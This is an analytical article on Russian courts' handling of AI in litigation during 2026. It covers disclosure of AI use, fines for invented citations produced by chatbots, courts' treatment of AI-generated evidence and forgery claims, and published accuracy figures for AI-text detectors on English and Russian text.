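A bill on AI was before parliament this summer, but given its purpose, it seems unlikely to include a rule on reporting AI use in statements of claim. Парламентская газета's *Депутаты рассмотрят законопроект о поддержке развития искусственного интеллекта* (2026) describes it as a basic law on supporting the development of AI. The State Duma, the lower house, announced on 25 June that its council had circulated the text (*Совет ГД направил в рассылку законопроект о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России*, 2026). Deputies were due to take the second reading on 8 July, a day after passing the first.

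A duty to report AI use would most naturally go in the two procedure codes. An amendment could set out which uses a party has to report, when, and what happens if it does not, and it could apply the same rule in both branches of the court system. The Supreme Court can propose legislation on matters within its competence, so it would not have to wait for deputies to act. Life.ru's article on the Samara practice mentions no such bill.

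Further guidance from the Supreme Court is more likely. In June one of its officials, Dmitry Yefimov, said that a planned review of cases involving AI would allow the Court to issue clarifications to other courts, according to Парламентская газета's *В Верховном суде рассказали о делах, где использовался ИИ* (2026). The subjects he listed included defamation and copyright, but not parties' disclosure of AI use. In September the Court's chairman, Igor Krasnov, approved a policy document on AI, which Garant.ru's *Правосудие в один клик* (2026) describes as dealing with the courts' own use of AI.

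The quickest fix would be for the Plenum to add a short passage to Resolution No. 12. If it copied only the civil sentence, commercial judges would have clear support for asking about AI-derived facts but not about AI-drafted legal argument. To cover the Samara request, the passage would also have to mention legal references and court decisions. Even then, the duty would rest on a clarification, and the objection that no statute imposes it would remain.

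A higher court might rule on the matter first, but parties have few ways to bring it there. In both branches, a party that objects to the AI question can raise the objection only in an appeal against the judgment. The appeal court normally overturns a judgment for a procedural error only if the error led, or could have led, to a wrong decision, and a question about drafting would seldom do that. The code does, however, let a person who is fined appeal against the fine separately. It may therefore remain unclear whether a commercial court can compel an AI disclosure until someone appeals against a fine for refusing to give one.

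## Invented court decisions in Russian filings and the fines for them

All the fines that Russian newspapers and court press services have reported so far are for false citations, not for using AI or failing to mention it. In June 2026 Парламентская газета still described Russian practice in cases involving AI as fragmentary. By early December, courts had imposed at least three fines of 5,000 to 50,000 roubles, and the Supreme Court had advised advocates to check documents they prepare with AI.

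### The reported cases

#### August: the Intellectual Property Court

An entrepreneur from Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, filed a cassation appeal with the Intellectual Property Court, a specialised commercial court in Moscow. The appeal contained 12 references to court practice. Some cited decisions that do not exist or attributed to courts conclusions they had never reached, according to Prime's *Суд оштрафовал бизнесмена за фейковую судебную практику, сгенерированную ИИ* (27 August 2026), which relays the court's press service. One supposedly came from a Supreme Court ruling.

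The entrepreneur's representative admitted using AI services but denied that the errors showed disrespect for the court. The representative attributed any inexact quotations to a technical error by whoever had compiled the document, and said that false references were isolated. Such an error would hardly explain citing a decision that does not exist, though it might explain a dropped word in a quotation. The court was not persuaded and fined the entrepreneur 5,000 roubles.

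The television channel Zvezda's *Россиянина оштрафовали на пять тысяч рублей за выдуманные ИИ решения судов* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court's Plenum requires litigants to disclose when they use AI to prepare procedural documents. This overstates the May resolution. The resolution did not apply to the entrepreneur's appeal, because the case was in a commercial court and the appeal cited false law rather than false facts. The entrepreneur was reportedly fined for the false citations.

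#### September: the Supreme Court's recommendation

Vedomosti reported the Supreme Court's recommendation to advocates on 9 September. The representative in that case had relied on a fake Supreme Court clarification generated by a neural network. This can do more damage than an invented regional court decision because of the weight judges give to real clarifications, but it is also easier to detect. The Plenum adopts a limited number of resolutions and the Court publishes them, so a lawyer can check a quotation against the official text in a few minutes.

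Vedomosti's summary of the case attributes the clarification to AI but does not establish whether the representative admitted using it or others inferred it. A recommendation carries no penalty of its own, but it may matter in later cases because an advocate who files an invented citation after September 2026 will find it harder to claim not to have known the risk.

#### The 50,000-rouble fines

The Commercial Court of the West Siberian Circuit fined a company 50,000 roubles over a cassation appeal that cited decisions missing from the open databases and contained invented quotations. The court treated this as disrespect, according to Prime's December article, which cites lawyers who connect such cases with the spread of neural networks. RuNews24's *Нейросеть подставила* (2 November 2026) is more definite about the role of AI, reporting that a Novosibirsk company left the preparation of its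 appeal to AI and was fined 50,000 roubles. This appears to be the same case, since the fines match and Novosibirsk is in the West Siberian Circuit.

Российская газета reports that a company called TsSS was fined the same amount, also over a cassation appeal. TsSS had cited a resolution by the Presidium of the Supreme Commercial Court, which headed the commercial courts until 2014, and a ruling by the Supreme Court. A check showed that some of the decisions did not exist and others were misquoted. The court accused the company of falsifying sources and trying to influence it with the "non-existent authority" of a top court. The company said it had used AI to prepare the text.

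The TsSS fine and the West Siberian fine may be the same case. Российская газета does not name the court that fined TsSS, but it quotes a North-Western Circuit ruling that AI use cannot excuse a false appeal. If that ruling concerned TsSS, the West Siberian fine was separate, unless the newspaper confused the circuits. The newspaper published its account on 5 October, so the TsSS fine predates the Samara court's questions about AI.

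#### October: the Vologda court

The 30,000-rouble fine on the Vologda company StroyAktiv arose from a claim for damages it had brought. The company cited the four untraceable decisions in a statement amending its demands, which it filed through My Arbitr.

StroyAktiv said it had copied the decisions from the internet, and Российская газета reports that both StroyAktiv and TsSS said they had used AI to prepare their texts. Both of StroyAktiv's explanations could be true, for example if it used a chatbot that searches the web or copied a page that someone else had generated with AI. The evidence that AI was involved is still weaker than in the Votkinsk entrepreneur's case, where the court's own press service reported the admission.

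None of these reports describes a court proving that a party used AI. The courts did not need proof, because they could check a citation by looking for the decision and, if it existed, reading it. AI came up mainly as an excuse. If StroyAktiv's lawyer had made up the four decisions without AI, the court could have imposed the same fine.

### Court fines for contempt

In commercial cases, Article 119 of the Commercial Procedure Code lets a court fine participants, and others present in the courtroom, for contempt. The maximum fine is 5,000 roubles for a citizen, 30,000 for an official and 100,000 for an organisation. The money goes to the federal budget, so it doesn't compensate an opponent who spent time looking for non-existent decisions.

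The judge must first decide whether the conduct amounts to disrespect. If the person facing the fine is in the courtroom, the judge can rule on the fine at the same hearing. Otherwise the judge schedules a hearing on the fine and notifies the person, who can explain what happened. The judge can still rule if the person doesn't attend.

Only the smallest of the reported fines reached the maximum allowed. An individual entrepreneur counts as a citizen for this purpose, so the Intellectual Property Court could not impose more than 5,000 roubles. It could have fined a limited company up to twenty times as much. StroyAktiv paid 30% of the maximum for an organisation, and the companies fined 50,000 roubles paid half of it. The amounts are therefore a poor guide to which court took the strictest view.

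The courts fined the companies and the entrepreneur rather than their representatives, who may well have written the filings. The legal reason, according to Российская газета, is that procedural rights belong to the party, so the party answers for how its representative uses them. The practical reason is that a representative can be fined no more than 5,000 roubles, which the newspaper does not consider a serious threat.

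A company can try to recover the fine from an outside lawyer as a loss caused by poor work. It will usually recover less from an in-house lawyer, because Russian labour law generally limits an employee's liability to one month's average pay.

It is less clear whether a careless mistake is disrespect. The Vologda court warned only about what parties do "deliberately", and the court in the TsSS case wrote of "knowingly false information". Neither phrase describes a lawyer who trusted a chatbot. One answer is that a signature on a filing implies that someone has read the decisions it cites. On that view, a lawyer who has not read them knowingly makes a false statement about their own work, even if they believe the decisions are real.

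The North-Western ruling makes whoever files a document responsible for the accuracy of its generated text. Klementiev and Kasatkina describe a similar approach in foreign cases, where litigants are liable for using AI without due diligence. This approach is easier to apply because the judge does not have to work out what the lawyer believed. However, it treats carelessness as contempt, which is hard to reconcile with the Vologda court's use of the word "deliberately". A company appealing against a fine could reasonably point this out, but the argument would probably fail if the company had cited four non-existent decisions and could not say where they came from.

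### Shifting the legal costs

Having to pay legal costs can hurt a party more than a fine. Normally the losing side in a commercial case reimburses the winner's court fee and reasonable legal expenses. Article 111 of the Commercial Procedure Code lets the judge charge all the costs to a party that abused its procedural rights or failed to perform its procedural duties, even if that party won. The misconduct must have had an effect, such as disrupting a hearing, delaying the case or obstructing a lawful judgment.

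Suppose the packaging supplier wins its claim for 1,000,000 roubles, and each side has spent 120,000 roubles on the case. The customer would ordinarily reimburse the supplier's 120,000. But the supplier's claim cited eight invented decisions, and the judge had to postpone the hearing for a month while the customer's lawyer looked for them. If the judge orders the supplier to pay all the costs, it must cover its own 120,000 and the customer's 120,000. This leaves it 240,000 roubles worse off than under the ordinary rule, which is more than twice the maximum fine for an organisation.

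Most invented citations would not meet this test. A judge who looks up a case number, finds nothing and ignores the citation loses a few minutes, and the hearing goes ahead. The rule also makes little difference when the party that cited the decisions loses, because that party would have to pay the costs anyway. The reports on StroyAktiv, TsSS and the Votkinsk entrepreneur mention fines but no special order on costs.

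### Discipline for advocates

Only advocates face professional discipline from the bar. Their ethics code requires them to follow procedural law and show respect for the court. The client or the judge hearing the case can complain about a breach to the regional bar chamber. A commercial court judge who finds that an advocate has broken the law can also issue a special ruling, separate from any fine, and send it to the chamber.

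The chamber's qualification commission examines the complaint and gives an opinion. The chamber's council then decides the case, and can issue a remark or a warning or end the advocate's status. Loss of status would be a severe response to one unchecked citation, but it is more likely if the advocate repeats the conduct or lies to the court about having checked.

Unlike a fine on the client, professional discipline penalises the person who made the mistake, but it applies only to advocates. Prime calls the Votkinsk entrepreneur's representative a lawyer (*yurist*), a word for anyone who practises law, advocate or not. Neither Prime's report nor Российская газета's account of the company fines mentions disciplinary proceedings. Advocates risk this penalty, but there is no reported example of it yet in a Russian case about invented citations.

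### Four situations

The supplier's claim shows how these penalties would apply. Its lawyer used a language model to draft the legal argument in paragraphs 12–19, which cite two court decisions.

If both decisions are real, the lawyer has read them, and the supplier does not mention AI, there is nothing false to punish. Lawyer Daria Morskova said in June that using AI is not a violation by itself and that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its content, according to RT's *Юрист Морскова предупредила о рисках использования ИИ для суда* (2026).

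The code also allows fines for failing to comply with a judicial act, so a judge who had expressly ordered the supplier to report AI use would have a better argument for a fine than one who had only invited it to. Courts use that power mainly to enforce judgments, and a party could object that it was never meant for questions about how a filing was drafted. No Russian court is reported to have fined anyone for failing to disclose AI use in an accurate filing.

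Disclosing that AI drafted the paragraphs does not excuse the supplier if one of the two decisions is invented. Under the North-Western court's reasoning, the supplier is responsible for the text whether or not it names the tool. Still, a supplier that told the judge in advance which paragraphs to treat with caution has behaved better than one that blamed AI only after the court noticed. Article 119 sets a maximum fine but no minimum, so the judge could impose a small fine, or let the supplier withdraw the citation and impose none. How a Russian court would treat an early, honest disclosure is still untested. The Votkinsk entrepreneur's case does not settle this, because the reported admission was part of the defence to an allegation of disrespect.

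The reported fines most closely match cases where a party cites an invented decision without disclosing its use of AI. Press reports do not mention any advance disclosure by StroyAktiv, TsSS or the entrepreneur, but failure to disclose AI use was not the stated offence. A judge in Samara who had asked about AI and received no answer might treat the silence as an aggravating factor and set a higher fine, within the same maximum.

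A knowingly false disclosure is the most serious of these situations, but courts have only threatened to punish it. Suppose the supplier declares that its lawyer read both decisions in full, but one of them does not exist. That declaration would justify a fine for disrespect even under the Vologda court's stricter wording, and it would give a bar chamber good grounds to discipline the lawyer, if the lawyer is an advocate. Life.ru's report on the Samara practice gives no example of such a fine.

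A false statement that the supplier used no AI would be just as dishonest but harder to punish, because proving that a cited decision is invented does not prove who or what invented it.

### Whether fines make disclosure unnecessary

A litigant could reasonably argue that the existing fines are enough. An invented citation wastes the court's time whether a chatbot or a person made it up, and the fines cover both. Accurate filings cause no such harm, so asking about AI burdens honest parties in a way the fines do not. It also encourages opponents to argue about how a document was written instead of whether it is correct.

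The argument depends on the fines being large enough and likely enough to change behaviour. Suppose a lawyer's time costs 4,000 roubles an hour and each decision takes 15 minutes to find and read. Checking StroyAktiv's four decisions would have cost 4,000 roubles, which is worth spending to avoid a 30,000-rouble fine only if the chance of being fined without the check is above about 13%. Checking the entrepreneur's 12 references would have cost 12,000 roubles, more than twice the maximum fine for a citizen. On these assumed figures, the fine alone would not justify that work even if the court were certain to impose it.

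Litigants have other reasons to check. A judge who finds one invented decision will probably trust the rest of the filing less, and a company may lose clients if the press reports its fine. These losses could easily exceed 5,000 roubles, but they also depend on someone noticing the invented decision, which may not happen often. According to Garant.ru, litigants have long been actively using chatbots to prepare their legal positions, yet the press has reported only a handful of fines.

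Kommersant's *Прецедент или галлюцинация* (July 2026) reports that Russian lawyers complain of being swamped with poor AI-generated filings. It also reports up to 827 cases with AI errors a year worldwide, despite more than $1.6 million in fines. This suggests that fines alone will not end the problem soon. It does not prove that fines fail, because AI use has grown at the same time and there might have been even more errors without them.

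A fine also deters only people who know they are taking a risk. A small business owner who believes a chatbot looks up real cases sees no reason to check them, however large the penalty. If the court asks how the party verified its citations, the owner learns that they need checking. This is the best argument for disclosure, and it holds even if no judge reads the answers closely.

But the question in Samara comes too late to prompt the claimant to check the claim before filing. It can still lead the claimant to correct the claim before the hearing, and both sides to check what they file later. Such a question could have improved StroyAktiv's amended demands, which were filed mid-case. The entrepreneur, TsSS and the company in the West Siberian case put their false citations in cassation appeals. A first-instance judge's question about filings in that court would not have covered those appeals,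 though it might have made the parties more careful. Higher courts would need to ask the same question themselves, preferably on the online filing form.

That form could leave out AI and require the person filing to confirm that they had opened every cited decision and compared every quotation with the original. This would prompt the same check and apply equally to a lawyer who copied bad citations from a website. Parties also would not have to decide when a rewritten paragraph stops being "generated". A careless lawyer might tick the box without reading anything, but could just as easily write a careless AI disclosure.

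A confirmation limited to citations would miss other mistakes, including some that harm only the party using AI. Kirillova gives the example of a claimant that asks a neural network to write an application to drop some or all of its claims. Under the Commercial Procedure Code, a claimant generally cannot bring a withdrawn claim again, so a badly worded application could cost it far more than any court fine, even if the document contains no false citation for a court to punish. Before accepting the withdrawal, a judge who knew that AI had written the application would have a reason to ask the claimant what it meant to give up.

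## AI-generated material offered as evidence

A judge can look up a court decision that a party cites, but evidence is often harder to check. If a supplier files a recording of a phone call in which the customer promises to pay, the recording may be the only trace of the call. If it is fake and the judge believes it, an appeal court that hears the same recording may well make the same mistake.

How much the use of AI matters therefore depends on whether anything else in the case can confirm the output. In the packaging dispute, the penalty on 1,000,000 roubles at 0.1% a day from 22 September to 31 October is 40,000 roubles. The judge can quickly check that sum, whether a person or an AI calculated it. A judge can also compare an AI summary with the contract, and a translator can compare an AI translation with the original letter. An AI estimate of a market price or a generated photograph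 can't be confirmed unless the party files further evidence.

Russian judges can refuse to add doubtful material to the case file, or they can accept it and give it little weight. The codes assign no fixed value to any kind of evidence, so a judge who accepts a document does not have to believe it.

### Chatbot answers

In Sverdlovsk Region, in the Urals, the advocate for a man accused of selling drugs used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to prepare an "analytical opinion". The trial court refused to add it to the file or examine it, and the appeal court upheld that decision, according to РИА Новости's *Суд не принял заключения DeepSeek по делу о наркотиках* (2026). The stated reason was that opinions prepared with the help of AI are not evidence under Article 74 of the Criminal Procedure Code.

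Article 74 lists the kinds of evidence allowed in a criminal case, including testimony, the opinions of experts and specialists, physical evidence and "other documents". The last category is broad and doesn't obviously exclude a chatbot's text. A more convincing reason to exclude the text would have been that nobody with special knowledge was responsible for it. The parties can't usefully question an advocate about why DeepSeek reached a conclusion, the way they can question a toxicologist about his or her own opinion. Taken literally, the courts' wording would also exclude a toxicologist's own report if AI had helped to write it up, which the courts probably did not intend.

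The defence argued that the amount seized was too small to produce a narcotic effect and that this disproved an intention to sell. РИА Новости does not say whether this argument came from DeepSeek. The advocate could have made it in a speech without a chatbot, and a specialist could have supported it with evidence. The court sentenced the man, who had a previous conviction, to prison.

In a land-rent dispute in Ukraine, a company asked an appeal court to examine answers from ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, as electronic evidence of the literal meaning of a clause in its lease. The appeal court refused, and the commercial chamber of Ukraine's Supreme Court rejected the company's complaint about the refusal, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's website. Judges interpret a contract by reading it. A chatbot's reading might be a good argument, which the company was free to adopt, but it doesn't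 prove what the parties agreed. A Russian commercial court would very likely treat such an answer the same way.

In an older Czech case, the Municipal Court in Prague treated it as common knowledge that ChatGPT 3.5 was not a reliable source of factual information, according to epravo.cz's *Jak může umělá inteligence pomoci firemním právníkům a advokátním kancelářím?* Common knowledge needs no proof, so the court could dismiss the chatbot's answer without hearing from an AI expert. The finding is now out of date because the models of late 2026 are far more accurate, so a court that wants to reject a current model's answer needs a reason specific to that answer.

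### Valuations and calculations

A Moscow court rejected an AI valuation of a KIA Sportage in a dispute between a divorced couple. The husband had kept the car, and the wife claimed half its value, relying on an AI service that priced it at 1.2 million roubles. The court instead used a professional valuer's figure of 812,000 roubles and ordered the husband to pay her 406,000, according to РИА Новости's *Суд в Москве отказался учитывать оценку стоимости автомобиля, сделанную ИИ* (2026). She would have received 600,000 under the AI valuation.

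The court objected that the generated answer did not account for the car's condition, mileage or trim. The same objection could apply to a person who averaged prices from online adverts. It does not settle whether a court would accept an estimate if a party gave the service the mileage, the trim and a set of photographs. That estimate would be harder to dismiss, but it would still depend on what the party chose to enter, and nobody would have inspected the car. A spouse who no longer has the car may not know its mileage. It is safer to ask the court to appoint a valuer.

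The husband's valuation also helped the court by giving it a better figure to use. Without it, the judge would have had to use a weak estimate, go without one, or suggest an expert valuation that neither side had asked for.

The wife disclosed in her claim that the figure came from AI, which made it easier for the court to ask what information the service had about this particular car. The Supreme Court's May guidance on civil cases now requires such disclosure.

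РИА Новости based both the Moscow and the Sverdlovsk stories on court papers it had but gave no case numbers, so the rulings are difficult for other lawyers to find and cite. Two rulings are also too few to establish how Russian courts generally treat AI output. The Sverdlovsk courts excluded a whole category of material, while the Moscow court explained what was wrong with one estimate. The Moscow reasoning is more useful to judges in other cases because they can apply it to good AI estimates as well as bad ones.

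### Expert reports prepared with AI

The press has not reported a Russian ruling on a report that a human expert prepared with AI, but the existing rules give a fairly clear idea of the problems. When a court appoints an expert, it sets the questions and warns the expert of criminal liability for a knowingly false opinion. The expert has to describe the methods used, and the court can call the expert to the hearing to answer questions. These rules are written for a person who did the work and can explain it.

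An accountant serving as an expert can explain the result after using AI to sort 3,000 invoices and checking the totals, but not after uploading the invoices, asking who owes what and signing the answer. In the second case, the signature implies an examination that nobody carried out. The opponent's best move is to ask the expert to reproduce one of the figures at the hearing. If the expert can't, the court can order a repeat examination by somebody else.

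Neither the May guidance nor the Samara questions, as reported, apply to experts, so a judge who wants to know how an expert used AI has to ask the expert directly. This is simplest when appointing the expert, because the ruling that sets out the expert's questions can also include a request to describe any AI tools among the methods.

### Altered images and recordings

Igor Krasnov, chairman of the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, said on 28 October that criminals use AI to falsify digital evidence, according to the Court. He was speaking to judges and court staff at the corporate university of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, at about the time the Samara court began asking parties about AI. He cited no cases or figures, so his remark is evidence of concern among the Court's leadership but not of how often such falsification happens.

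Outright fabrication, such as a synthetic recording of a customer promising to pay, is the easiest kind to judge morally but may be the hardest to detect. Honest alteration is harder to judge. Suppose the supplier's security camera caught a blurred lorry at the customer's gate, and the supplier used AI to sharpen the number plate. The program can fill in plausible digits, much as a language model fills in a case number, and the supplier may sincerely believe they are the real ones. A judge should ask for the original file, and the supplier would be wise to submit it with the sharpened version anyway.

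The same technology gives dishonest parties a way to deny real recordings. A customer who did promise to pay can now suggest that the voice is synthetic. This takes no effort, but the supplier may have to find the phone, the original file and the operator's call records to respond. The accusation is riskier if the customer makes it through a forgery claim, the formal statement that an opponent's evidence is falsified.

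### How a forgery claim works

Suppose the customer in the packaging dispute believes that the supplier used AI to produce a delivery note with a copied signature. Any participant in a commercial case can make a forgery claim under Article 161 of the Commercial Procedure Code. The steps are as follows:

1. The customer tells the court in writing that the delivery note is falsified. It should explain why, for example because the person whose signature appears on the note was abroad that day.
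2. The judge explains the criminal consequences. The supplier could face prosecution for falsifying evidence, and the customer for a knowingly false accusation.
3. The judge asks whether the supplier agrees to exclude the note from the evidence. If it agrees, the judge excludes it and normally does not investigate further.
4. If the supplier refuses, the judge must check the claim. The judge can order an expert examination, ask for the original note, or request other evidence such as the driver's waybill and the warehouse log.
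5. The judge records the result and decides the case with or without the note.

Withdrawing the note is not an admission of forgery, but the supplier then has to prove delivery another way. If it has no other evidence, it will probably lose the 1,000,000 roubles. If the check finds nothing wrong, the note stays in the file and the judge weighs it with the other evidence. If the note is false, the judge disregards it and can inform the investigating authorities. The supplier could still win on the waybill and the log, though the judge will probably trust them less after finding that it forged the note.

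The rule is looser in the courts of general jurisdiction, where a judge who receives a forgery claim may order an expert examination or invite the parties to submit other evidence under Article 186 of the Civil Procedure Code. The article does not set out the warning or the offer to exclude the document.

Article 303 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime for participants in civil cases, including business disputes, and their representatives to intentionally falsify evidence. A director commits this offence by telling an image generator to put the customer's signature on a blank delivery note and filing the result. Filing a sharpened photograph in the honest belief that it is accurate is not an offence under the article, nor is trusting a chatbot's summary of a contract. The offence is generally complete once the party presents the false evidence to the court, so withdrawing it later does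 not undo the crime. Withdrawal often makes prosecution less likely, however, because the court never establishes whether the document was false.

A forgery claim does not work against an invented citation in a legal argument, because the citation is not evidence. The opponent would ordinarily point out that the cited decision does not exist and leave the judge to consider a fine.

### Whether AI-prepared material counts as forged

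Evgeny Masharov, deputy head of a commission of Russia's Civic Chamber, an advisory body, said in November that parties can challenge materials prepared with neural networks as forged. RT's *Эксперт напомнил о праве оспорить в суде созданные нейросетью доказательства* (2026) relays the statement from the news agency TASS. Masharov added that a party in a civil case must notify the court when it submits such evidence, while in a commercial case the court still has to assess where the data came from. The two branches' current guidance differs in the same way.

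A party can make a forgery claim against an AI-generated document as it can against any other, but the use of AI is not itself a ground for the claim. The Supreme Court Plenum's December 2021 guidance on first-instance commercial cases limits the procedure to signs that somebody forged a document, for instance by backdating it, faking a signature or inserting text. A complaint that a document's contents are untrue does not qualify, and the judge considers it when weighing the evidence in the ordinary way.

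The wife's AI estimate of the KIA's value was 388,000 roubles above the professional valuation, but it was not a forgery, because she said that AI had produced it. A delivery note with a generated signature is a forgery, just as it would be if someone had traced the signature by hand. A table of deliveries is harder to classify. If the supplier says that AI compiled the table from its invoices and three rows are wrong, the table is unreliable. If the supplier presents the same table as an export from its accounting system, it has lied about what the document is, and a forgery claim makes much more sense.

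The 2021 guidance includes, among its examples of forgery, making a document specially for submission to the court. The Plenum evidently had in mind documents backdated to before the dispute, since the example accompanying the phrase is a document whose date does not match the time of its creation. A broader reading would cover most AI calculations, but it would also cover most expert reports.

Masharov also explained that the procedure works in practice because parties often withdraw disputed documents voluntarily. After a forgery claim, the court warns the opponent of criminal liability and may order an examination or request more material. This is useful when the documents are fake, but it can also push a nervous party into withdrawing an accurate one. For example, a small company that has truthfully disclosed that AI prepared its table of deliveries may withdraw the table after the warning,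 even if every row is correct.

That risk is a reasonable objection to disclosure rules, since an honest answer gives the opponent something to attack. But the risk is limited because the opponent also hears a warning about false accusations, and a bare claim that AI made the evidence gives the judge little to check. Disclosure is also a decent defence, since a party that told the court from the start that AI produced a table can hardly be accused of passing it off as something else.

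### The Supreme Court's review of AI cases

The Supreme Court announced a review of cases involving AI on 27 May 2026, six days after the Plenum adopted its guidance on civil cases. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026) quotes the Court as calling it the first nationwide analysis of its kind, covering all types of proceedings. The Court is starting with how often AI is the subject of a lawsuit or an offence.

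Evidence is a small part of the review. *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*, a notice from the Russian law firm KKMP, lists the main questions. Courts are to report on who should be the defendant, and who should pay, when a decision made by AI causes harm. The list also includes defamation with deepfakes, the use of copyrighted work to train AI, chatbot fraud, challenges to official decisions based on AI recommendations, and offences recorded by facial recognition systems. Items near the end cover courts' recognition of AI-generated documents and expert opinions, and appeals on the ground that the judge used AI.

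Grouping generated documents and expert opinions together could hide the most important differences. A useful answer would distinguish between an unchecked AI estimate, an expert's opinion in which AI did some of the sorting, and a fabricated contract, for which the courts already have a procedure.

Парламентская газета reports that Dmitry Yefimov, the Supreme Court official who called practice in this area fragmentary in June, said the review would establish how many such cases there had been and what they were about, and would identify conflicts in the law. One of his examples was a drug case in which the accused denied belonging to an organised group, arguing that AI could have replaced its other members. That dispute is about AI's role in the alleged crime and has little in common with the Sverdlovsk advocate's attempt to file a DeepSeek opinion, although both would count as drug cases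 involving AI.

The Court gave no completion date for the review, and the press had reported no results by early December. The Moscow Times describes the clarifications due after the review as binding, which overstates their formal status.

The review can count only cases in which somebody noticed the AI. The Moscow wife named her source and the Sverdlovsk advocate named DeepSeek, so a court clerk searching for relevant rulings can find those cases. If a judge accepts a generated photograph as real, the judgment won't mention AI. The count is likely to miss many of the most successful deceptions, as well as much accurate AI-assisted evidence that nobody had reason to question.

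## How a court can check what a party reports

A judge who receives an AI disclosure can often use public records and the case file to check whether the filing is true. Checking whether AI wrote it is harder, because the finished text contains only traces of how it was written weeks earlier.

### Looking up a cited decision

Suppose paragraph 14 of the packaging supplier's claim quotes a decision on late payment. It gives a case number beginning with A55, the name of the Commercial Court of the Volga Circuit and a date in March 2025. Anyone can check this free of charge in the commercial courts' online case database, the *Kartoteka arbitrazhnykh del*:

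1. **Case number.** Enter the number. If the case exists, its page names the parties and lists the decisions in it.
2. **Court.** See whether the named court heard the case. Samara cases normally go to the Volga Circuit in cassation, so an A55 number attributed to the North-Western Circuit is suspicious even before the search.
3. **Date.** Find the decision with that date. A gap of a few days may be an honest slip, because courts often announce the outcome first and issue the full text later.
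4. **Quotation.** Open the decision, compare the quotation word for word and read the surrounding paragraphs. The quoted sentence may be the court's summary of an argument that it went on to reject.

The Vologda court could not find the rulings that StroyAktiv cited, so it did not check the quotations. Российская газета does not say whether the four cases themselves exist. A model can produce a real case number by chance, so finding the number is not enough to verify the citation.

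The first three steps catch a decision that does not exist, and the fourth catches an invented quotation. All four miss a misdescription of a real decision if the filing quotes the decision accurately or not at all. To catch that, the judge has to read the whole decision, and also look further down the case page to see whether a higher court overturned it.

A failed search does not always prove that a decision is invented. The party may have mistyped the case number, or the court may have heard the case in closed session and not published the text online. Decisions of the courts of general jurisdiction are harder to find because those courts publish on their own websites, remove the names of individuals and withhold some categories, including many family cases. The fair next step is to ask the party for a copy. A lawyer who has read the decision should be able to supply one or say where to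 find it.

A court has to check factual statements differently, by comparing them with the contract, the delivery note and the other documents in the file. The courts plan to use software to help with this by pointing judges to contradictions in the materials of large cases, according to *Нейросети дадут подсказки истцам и укажут на противоречия документов* (October 2026), published by the legal news agency РАПСИ.

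### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector gives a text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Its accuracy depends on both the share of AI texts it catches and the share of human texts it wrongly flags. A looser threshold raises both shares.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DetectRL-X*, divide detectors into statistical and neural ones. A statistical detector runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable it is. In the simplest version, the score is the average log-probability of each word, given the words before it:

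score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word n | all earlier words)]

Language models tend to choose likely words, so a high predictability score suggests AI. But a claim that copies an article of the Civil Code, as thousands of claims do, is highly predictable even if a person wrote it.

A neural detector is a model trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. It is usually more accurate on texts like those in its training data, but may do much worse on other kinds. A user can now also ask a general chatbot whether AI wrote a text.

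### Tests on English text

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on unedited English text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news and academic writing. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a plain prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one.

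One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. The view that detectors are little better than guesswork is out of date for this kind of text.

The results are worse when a person and a model have both worked on the text. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues included human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. The leading general models detected the AI wording in about 77–81% of these texts.

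Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked a model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the unaltered abstracts from 2013–15, so the flags were a response to the AI editing. But a reader could not tell from a flag whether an author had asked a model for better sentences or for the whole text.

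In the same experiment, Karr and colleagues put the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and more than 96% of them then passed as human. A dishonest party could easily do the same. A supplier that openly used AI to tidy its prose could therefore look more suspicious than one that generated all its text and disguised it.

Commercial detectors often have a "mixed" label for texts of this kind, but relying on it makes false accusations more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" results and accepted lower confidence.

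### Tests on Russian text

A detector trained on Russian can also perform well. For *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained two detectors on texts from 38 language models, including the Russian systems GigaChat and YaGPT. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the detectors caught 92% and 98% of the AI texts in the Russian test set. Binoculars, a statistical detector tested without training on Russian, almost completely failed. The texts included news, reviews, stories and other general writing, but no court filings.

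*DetectRL-X* tested 12 detectors in eight languages, including Russian. The best average F1 score across all eight languages was about 96% when detectors had to separate human from AI text, and 88% when they also had to recognise human text that AI had refined. An F1 score falls when a detector misses AI text or flags text wrongly.

*AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (Batura, Bruches et al., 2025) describes a contest on Russian scientific abstracts, including some in law. Teams had to say whether a person or an AI model wrote each abstract and, if a model, which one. The winning system was right 86% of the time. Naming the model is harder than detecting whether AI was involved, so the figure probably understates how well the system could detect AI involvement alone.

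Formal writing is a more serious problem for a court. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) assembled 1,882 Russian texts and trained a classifier in 18 rounds, testing it each time on a group of texts left out of the training. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of human texts as AI-generated in the median round and 31% in the worst. For formal academic prose, the figures were 6.6% and 52%. The human texts all dated from before 2022, so ChatGPT could not have written any of them.

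Kirichenko suggests that strict instructions and editorial rules push human writing towards the regularity that detectors use as a sign of AI. Statements of claim also follow strict rules. The test included no statements of claim and used Kirichenko's own classifier rather than a commercial product, so its error rates do not transfer directly to a Samara court. They are still a good reason not to assume that a detector's advertised accuracy will hold there.

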